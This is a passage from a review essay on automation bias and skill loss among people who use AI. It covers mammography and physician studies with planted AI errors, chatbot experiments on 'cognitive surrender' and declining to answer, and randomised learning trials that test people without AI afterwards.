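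The AI's false alarms did no such harm. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so when the AI displayed three prompts on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them both miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Everyone read without the AI first, so the design can't separate the AI's effect from such a change.

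Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But this also takes readers more time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no prompts to 34 seconds for images with four or more.

### Physicians trained in AI literacy

People may accept wrong advice because nobody has taught them how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025 the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the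 physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those with the planted errors 73.3, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group put the correct diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5 per cent of cases, the second in 76.1 per cent. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases.

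However, the trial is poor evidence against training. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that all 44 physicians had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. They might have done even worse without the training.

Other evidence suggests that training may help people use good advice, though this may be a different skill from catching a model's errors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial also from Pakistan, trained physicians who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for trained physicians with conventional resources only.

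General warnings may not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable. Information about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw the model's overall accuracy together with a confidence rating for each recommendation.

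### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people without special training use a general-purpose chatbot. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave propose that AI now works as a System 3, outside the brain. When a person offloads part of a task, System 2 stays active and makes use of what the AI returns. In cognitive surrender, the person does not deliberate at all. They tie automation bias to specific errors and describe surrender as a broader disposition to depend on the machine. They don't think surrender is always irrational, because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

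Their experiments used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the main experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could choose to use a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification in both cases.

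People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right, while people with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right where it was accurate and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed its right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. People who said they trusted AI followed its wrong advice more often, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

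The 79.8 per cent figure does not measure how many people changed their minds. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants did not commit to an answer before consulting it. Someone who already thought the ball cost ten cents, and then read the same answer from the chatbot, counts as having followed wrong advice.

The drop in accuracy is better evidence of influence. People working alone got 46 per cent of questions right. If those who consulted the chatbot on a question would otherwise have done as well, Shaw and Nave's figures imply that they got about 92 per cent right when its advice was right and only about 19 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice would then have lost them a correct answer on roughly 27 of every hundred questions. This assumption probably slightly overstates how well they would have done alone, since people who dislike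 effortful thinking used the chatbot more.

### How good the AI has to be

Whether access to such a chatbot helps on average depends on how often it is right. If *p* is the share of questions on which it is right, the average accuracy of people who have it is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*). This equals the 45.8 per cent that people achieve alone when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36 per cent

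In that setting, any AI that is right more often than this raises average accuracy. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, so people were somewhat more accurate with it (about 51 per cent) than without it.

The chatbot could help its users despite being less accurate than they were, because they had some ability, though not much, to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. They rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong advice and only 7.3 per cent of the right advice. If they had copied every answer, the chatbot would have needed to be right at least 45.8 per cent of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy.

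The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot in the same way however accurate it was, which is unlikely. People would probably abandon a chatbot that was wrong two times out of three, and would use it more, and perhaps check it less, if it were nearly always right. If their behaviour did stay the same and the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time, the participants would get 69 per cent of the questions right. The chatbot's errors would lower their accuracy by less than one point compared with working alone. They would be 26 points less accurate than the chatbot, mainly because they so often didn't ask it.

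### Time pressure, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on the chatbot more under time pressure. They gave some of their 485 participants 30 seconds per question and the others unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as the baseline. On that question, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It did not increase use of the chatbot, which participants consulted on 49.9 per cent of questions with the time limit and 53.9 per cent without it. There was no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

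But the chatbot's right answers became more useful. People under pressure who consulted it at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was accurate, more than double what people under pressure got without it. When it was wrong, they got 12.1 per cent right.

Another experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether motivation would protect people from wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong advice, against 20.0 per cent in the group without money or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right advice. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong, but still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

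Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. The rejection rates support this, but the comparison with people's accuracy without the chatbot complicates it. Incentives and feedback raised that accuracy from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, but accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose less, from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 18.7 points in the group given incentives and feedback, and by 11.7 points in the other group.

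The same break-even calculation can be made for each condition:

| Condition | Right, alone | Right, accurate AI | Right, wrong AI | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Unlimited time, frequent users | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
| 30 seconds per question, frequent users | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| No money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
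| Money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The figures below the first row are rough because the baseline in those experiments rests on a single question per person, and in the two rows for frequent users it includes people who hardly used the chatbot. But the last row agrees with the observed results. The motivated group got 63.3 per cent of questions right with the chatbot and 64.2 per cent without it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. People who reason better unaided need a more accurate AI before it helps them.

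### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI affects whether people say they don't know an answer. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let participants decline to answer any of them. Language models tend to get such details wrong because little text online mentions them, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did.

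In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. In a replication, in which the researchers supplied wrong answers written in advance, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. Having to ask for the advice made little difference. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen without being requested, as it now does in many search engines, 1 per cent declined, compared with 35 per cent without AI.

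In another experiment the researchers measured confidence and also tried money. For some participants a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing. The results were as follows:

| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

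With these payments, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI were right 17 per cent of the time and almost never declined, so on average they lost money by answering. The payments led them to ask the AI slightly less often, 4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44, and to get more answers right, but did not significantly increase their willingness to decline. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question in a further experiment, the share who declined with AI rose from 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without AI.

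This experiment offered money without feedback on each question. Shaw and Nave offered both, which seems to have had more effect. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether the money or the feedback matters.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on AI cannot be explained as sensible, because the AI in their experiments was nearly always wrong, while in most studies it is usually right. But participants could hardly know that the researchers had picked questions on which it would fail. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but were frequently right on the others, so a person used to models like these would have had some grounds for trust. The experiments do show that people extend trust in a system to questions it has no good basis for answering, and that a fluent answer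 does not alert them to the problem. Keren's distinction between being an expert and being authoritative on a particular question, which he drew for human experts, fits this case well.

### Good advice ignored, and bad advice from people

People sometimes make too little use of advice that researchers have not tampered with. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 for the physicians without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases.

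This looks like underreliance. The physicians would have done much better by copying the model's best answers, but they may never have seen them. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. The physicians may also have fixed on their own first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure which of these happened.

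Sánchez offers a more general hypothesis. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it quickly by looking there. When the AI proposes a diagnosis for a complicated case, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Physicians can't readily tell when to accept such advice, so even a model more accurate than they are adds little. The hypothesis would explain why the same people rely too little on good advice and too much on bad advice, though nobody has tested it directly.

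In the Pakistani trial, trained physicians gained 27.5 points from a language model, after adjustment. This seems to show what training could add, although these physicians had much more room to improve than their American counterparts. Without a model, the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6 per cent and the Americans 74 per cent. Even with access to the model, the trained physicians scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

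The tendency to follow wrong advice may not be specific to machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label, and Sánchez describes the loss of accuracy as similar in both cases.

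So at least some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary human tendency to take advice when unsure. The label on the advice can still matter. In Klingbeil's experiment on cooperation, people followed advice attributed to an AI and largely ignored the same advice attributed to an expert. Even so, a high rate of following wrong AI advice is not enough to show that AI is worse than the alternative, which is often a colleague who is also sometimes wrong.

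### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study. In the mammography experiment, 27 radiologists each read forty test images with twelve planted errors, so together they saw 324 wrong suggestions. If only one suggestion in a hundred had been wrong, they would have seen about eleven.

The experiments therefore measure how often people accept wrong advice once they get it, but not how much harm people come to in ordinary use, which also depends on how often the advice is wrong. For example, if 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would classify about 62 per cent of images correctly. If 2 per cent were wrong and they behaved in the same way, they would classify 78.5 per cent correctly, close to the 79.7 per cent they manage with right suggestions. This is why Sánchez treats the reader experiments as evidence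 that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice and not as estimates of the size of the effect in practice.

In studies without planted errors, readers tend to do better with AI, at least in mammography. According to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without an approved commercial system. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI.

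The largest test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, as many missed cancers eventually would, were no more common with AI (1.55 per thousand against 1.76). The results do not show whether radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, only that the mistakes they missed did not outweigh the benefits of using it.

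Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can put an error anywhere, but a real system may fail most on the cases that people also find difficult, where they are least likely to notice. Laboratory participants may be careless because they risk nothing by being wrong, or careful because they know they are being studied. An attentive person also has many chances to become suspicious of a system that is wrong three times in ten, but few with one that has been right for months.

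### Errors that become rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, applies this to cancer screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If about 0.4 per cent of the women in a North American screening programme have the disease, an AI that removed half the scans from the radiologists' workload would at most double the rate among the rest, to 0.8 per cent. Cancers would still be rare, so radiologists would still be prone to missing them.

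As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, so a person checking it will probably miss a larger share of them. But this is an inference from research on tumours, and none of the experiments described above compared an AI that is often wrong with one that is seldom wrong.

Inattention is one reason people accept wrong advice, but careful readers may accept it too. Suppose a careful reader doubts 80 per cent of an AI's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. If the AI is wrong 30 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of her doubts are justified. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, only about 7 per cent are. She could then reasonably act on fewer of her doubts, but she would miss a larger share of the AI's errors. So experiments with many planted errors may exaggerate how often people meet wrong advice and understate how readily they accept it from a system that is nearly always right.

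The radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial on the eye-tracking study that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. The hospital already knows the right answers for these cases, so the test does not depend on anyone's vigilance.

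## Trials of what people can do once the AI is taken away

Experiments on wrong advice measure how people perform while they can see the machine's answer. They don't show whether the analyst could still rate a fund if the assistant went offline, or whether she ever learned how. Learning trials give a randomly chosen group access to the AI while everyone practises, then test everyone without it. If people chose for themselves, those who used the chatbot might be the ones who already found the subject hard.

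Testing people without the AI matters because a score achieved with its help partly reflects the AI's ability. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well people do while practising, from learning, the change that lasts after a delay and under new conditions. According to Fan's review of these trials, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), either can change without the other. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who work well with AI as "basically borrowing skills" from it.

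The tests differ from trial to trial, so researchers often state results in standard deviations. They divide the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*d* = (average after practice with AI − average after practice without AI) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.2 means the average person who practised with AI scores higher than 42% of the people who practised without it. With a *d* of −0.7, that falls to 24%.

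### Practising with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with closely similar problems. The school places pupils in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. One group practised with their books and notes, and another used a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used a tutor built on the same model, whose hidden instructions contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers commonly see, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer.

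In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with books averaged 28 out of 100 during practice, those with the plain chatbot 42, and those with the tutor about 65. In the exam, pupils who had used books averaged 32.1 and those who had used the plain chatbot 26.7, which is 17 per cent lower (*d* of about −0.19). Those who had used the tutor averaged 31.7, so their higher practice scores brought no gain in the exam. The plain-chatbot group did not think they had learned less than the others, and the tutor group believed they had done significantly better.

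Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot harmed pupils' exam results mainly because pupils relied on it instead of working through the problems. Its mistakes were another possible cause, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the question pupils asked most often. If pupils had learned those mistakes, they should have lost the most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong. They did much worse on those problems during practice, but in the exam there was no reliable extra loss from its logic errors, which were more common, and only a weak sign of one from its arithmetic errors.

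*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had had the AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone (*d* = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more of the problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

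That first gap is probably overstated. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who got their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment they screened people with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 (*d* = −0.20), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The gap there was 76 per cent against 89 (*d* = −0.42), with more skipping again.

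Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel slow, so people give up sooner. But participants earned the same fee however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping problems, and some may have resented losing the tool. The AI sessions lasted only minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so it is not known whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

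Together, the two trials suggest that a more accurate chatbot would solve only part of the problem. The Turkish tutor, unlike the plain chatbot, had the correct solutions and gave hints. That trial can't separate the effects of the two, but people still did worse after using GPT-5, which also had the correct solutions, so the hints are more likely to have protected the tutor's users.

### Learning a new tool, a new puzzle or a new subject

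Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points (*d* = −0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing errors taught people to find them. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average,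 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half reported at least seven years of coding. They were new to the Trio library but not to programming, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. People with the assistant weren't slower, and the quiz measured what they had picked up about one library in their first hour with it. The paper therefore doesn't show that AI makes people slower or dumber, though the blogger Goedecke complains in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that readers treat it as proof of both. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study code that already ran.

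A trial with logic puzzles gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order by following five clues. In the middle phase, some could ask for help, which revealed the position of one object but lost them a fraction of a point. The helper was a simple program that was presented as AI and was always right. The researchers set the size of the deduction at random, because a smaller deduction should lead people to ask for help more often.

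People who never had access to help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute between the first and last phases, neither of which offered help. Those with expensive help sped up by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if help displaces learning, but the difference between cheap help and none passes only a lenient statistical test. The three groups were equally accurate at the end and differed most clearly in speed, with people who had had cheap help taking 112 seconds per puzzle and those who had had none taking 92. People who asked for help also did worse in the last phase than their middle-phase scores predicted, so an employer who judged them by their assisted work would have overrated them.

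In other trials, AI improved people's work but not their learning. Fan's review describes a 2025 experiment with 117 people, by a different Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT raised the quality of essays but not what the writers learned about the subject or could apply elsewhere. The people with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which the researchers called metacognitive laziness. The trial with the longest gap between practice and test in the review, 45 days, is Barcaui's 2025 study of 120 undergraduates. Students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test than students who had studied in the traditional way. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, also links overdependence on chatbots to poorer memory in its 2025 review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*.

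The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is a weaker source. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, on 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Brain activity was least connected in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people returned for the session in which the researchers swapped the conditions, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. An easier task would also be expected to lower brain activity, so the result alone is little evidence of what the writers would later be able to do.

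### Trials in which access helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain, unlike the trials above, which found losses. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. About half could use any AI they liked and had a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) open. The others could use only ordinary sources. Proctors watched both groups.

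On a test straight afterwards, without AI, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3 (*d* = 0.28). On a surprise test a week later, they scored 3.9 points above the other group's average of 50.0 (*d* = 0.21). The essays they wrote that day without AI were also better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both later results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first result has a different weakness, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces *d* to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how one identifies them. No one broke the rules in the second session.

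Tutoring trials give similar results. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomised 334 university students preparing for an exam with prize money. One group had only textbook excerpts, a second also had a tutor built on GPT-4, and a third got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall. The students who had it from the start did best, which counts against the view that learners should always struggle alone first.

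Contractor and Reyes collected fourteen other trials that compared AI with no AI and ended with an unaided test. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Among the larger trials, pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks and gained 0.26. In Nigeria, 759 secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot in teacher-led sessions and gained 0.24, and 0.21 on the school's ordinary exam. But programming students in Munich who used either ChatGPT or a purpose-built tutor did better on an exercise and no better on the supervised test that followed. Children learning Python with OpenAI's Codex did 1.67 standard deviations better during training and no better immediately afterwards.

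The positive average of 0.19, which includes the Turkish trial, is the best single summary for students. But it excludes working professionals and people recruited online, so it leaves out two of the clearest negative results, those for Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Liu's adults.

Fan cites larger average effects. One, 0.7 for ChatGPT, measures performance, much of which people achieved while using the tool. Another is 0.42 for mathematics, but the researchers who compiled it suspect that journals publish favourable results more readily. Students don't seem to have learned much more with better models, at least among the generations researchers have compared. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 reasons better.

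### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of AI use. Those who had the assistant write all their code scored 39 per cent on the quiz, those who gradually came to do so scored 35, and those who kept asking it to check or repair their code scored 24. People who asked only about concepts scored 65 per cent, and those who asked for explanations along with the code scored 68. Two people who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86.

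Liu and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how they had used the AI, and Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the chat logs. All three trials show the same split:

| Unaided result | Mostly had the AI do the work | Used the AI to understand | No access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 65% | 76% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin, Trio quiz | about 33% | about 69% | 67% |
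| Contractor and Reyes, test after a week | 0.24 SD below those without access | 0.24 SD above those without access | (baseline) |

The last row excludes students who did some of each. It is also the least reliable row, because its first column covers only about six students.

The researchers randomised access to the AI but let people choose how to use it, so the table does not establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who is already lost is more likely to ask for the answer. The programmers who kept asking the assistant to repair their code took 31 minutes, longer than any other group, but their repeated requests could be a result of difficulty as easily as a cause of it.

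Liu's data show how strong this selection can be. Twelve per cent of the people with access said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89 per cent of the test problems. The control group, which also practised without AI, solved 77 per cent. Access to a tool they ignored can hardly have made these people better at fractions, so they must have been better or more determined to begin with, even though an easy three-problem pretest showed no significant difference. Randomisation should have put a similar share of such people in the control group. Without those people, the control group would have averaged about 75 per cent. People who used the AI averaged about 68 per cent, so using it lowered their scores by roughly seven percentage points. The data can't show how that loss divides between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

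In the logic-puzzle trial, Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. Both results allow for ability and effort. They would fit the idea that help does harm only when it replaces reasoning. However, the trial has the same limit, because people also chose how long to think.

Trials that steer people towards one kind of use give firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave learners the same AI tool with and without guidance, and in four of them the guided learners did better on a later unaided test. Students using the Turkish tutor outscored those using the plain chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. Written advice on how to use the AI raised scores by 0.22 in one trial, and having pupils take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 in another. A structured series of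 prompts raised them by 0.78, in a trial with only 95 students. The other two trials found no improvement in scores. In one, students learning Esperanto received written guidance and pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores did not rise.

Withholding answers isn't enough if learners don't know what to do instead. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, those who received direct feedback from an AI were far more likely to revise their work than those who received only prompts to reflect, because beginners often couldn't turn the prompts into action. This is indirect evidence, since revising more doesn't necessarily mean learning more. The largest gain in Fan's review came from a trial with 968 people that reversed the usual roles. Participants practised responding to others with empathy while the AI judged their attempts and coached them, and they improved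 by 0.98 standard deviations.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that the losses come from tasks that people learn by doing the work themselves. People get better at fractions by solving them, and a chatbot that supplies the answers removes that practice. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and concepts about an unfamiliar subject, and the test covered that subject rather than the essay they wrote. They spent about five percentage points less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. On this view, they were using ChatGPT to learn the material. Barcaui's undergraduates are a possible exception, since they too were studying course material and still remembered less.

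Time spent probably matters as well. Contractor and Reyes fixed the length of the session, and both groups used nearly all of it. They warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, in which case they could learn more per minute but less overall. A study of Chinese secondary pupils that they cite supports this. Pupils who used AI lost ground in exams mainly if they were among the quickest to finish their homework, while users who took as long as everyone else scored just as well. Again, though, the pupils chose how long to spend.

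Without supervision, participants may use AI when told not to, which distorts the results. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did so after stern warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Cheating during practice makes the two groups more alike and hides any effect, while cheating on the final test inflates the scores of whichever group does more of it. Liu and colleagues could only ask their online participants not to use other help. Proctors in the Middlebury trial could see the screens, which is one reason to give it weight despite its modest size.

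Experience may also change the effect, although the evidence is thin. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why a suggested clause is better than their own, while beginners accept it without understanding why. Shen and Tamkin found that experience did not protect programmers, but those programmers were new to what they had to learn.

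Stronger incentives alone do not explain the pattern. Contractor and Reyes rewarded right answers with lottery tickets, while Liu and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, which might explain some of the difference. But the Turkish pupils still relied on the plain chatbot even though their practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

### From an hour of practice to years of skill

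These trials come closer than any other evidence to testing for never-skilling, but each covers only a small part of a skill. A programmer who scores 50 per cent after her first hour with Trio may catch up in her second week, when the assistant's code fails and she has to find out why, or she may hand that problem to the assistant too. Liu and colleagues suggest that relying on AI reinforces itself, since each answer makes unaided work feel slower by comparison, but their data cover only a single short session. Trials of this kind also can't show whether existing skills will fade, which researchers have studied in other ways, for example among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

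Another objection is that a test without AI measures a skill people will rarely need. Few would worry that pupils who practise with a calculator do worse at long division if they will always have one. Liu and colleagues answer that fractions are a step towards algebra, so the skill matters even if nobody does fractions by hand. For professionals, the better answer is that somebody has to check the AI's work, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers fell furthest behind on finding faults in code. None of these trials tested whether the people who had learned less also let more of the AI's mistakes through.

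Records from online platforms cover longer periods but lack randomisation. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores on later supervised tests fell while their unsupervised scores rose. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were improving.

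*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for similar signs among competitive programmers and finds that newer cohorts practise in a style that resembles working with AI. Its checks suggest that the shift is real and does not merely reflect differences in ability or established users taking up AI. The paper states that these checks do not show that AI caused the shift.

Companies that run general-purpose assistants hold far more data than either platform, but their records show what people produced, not what they could do alone afterwards. Fan found no study at any meaningful scale that links people's conversations with a general assistant to their later unaided results. The review proposes linking the two, with users' consent, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the user's own attempt.

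## Professional skill before and after automation

Few learning trials last longer than a term, while a doctor or pilot may work with the same kind of machine for twenty years. To find out whether using the machine weakens a skill people already have, researchers need to measure their unaided performance before they start using it and again afterwards. In medicine, hardly anyone had done this until recently. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles on the subject, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Two studies of colonoscopy have now measured unaided performance before and after, and their results conflict, although Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, worked on both.

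### Fewer adenomas on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. One type of polyp, called an adenoma, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes it. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems analyse the video as the camera moves and mark anything that resembles a polyp.

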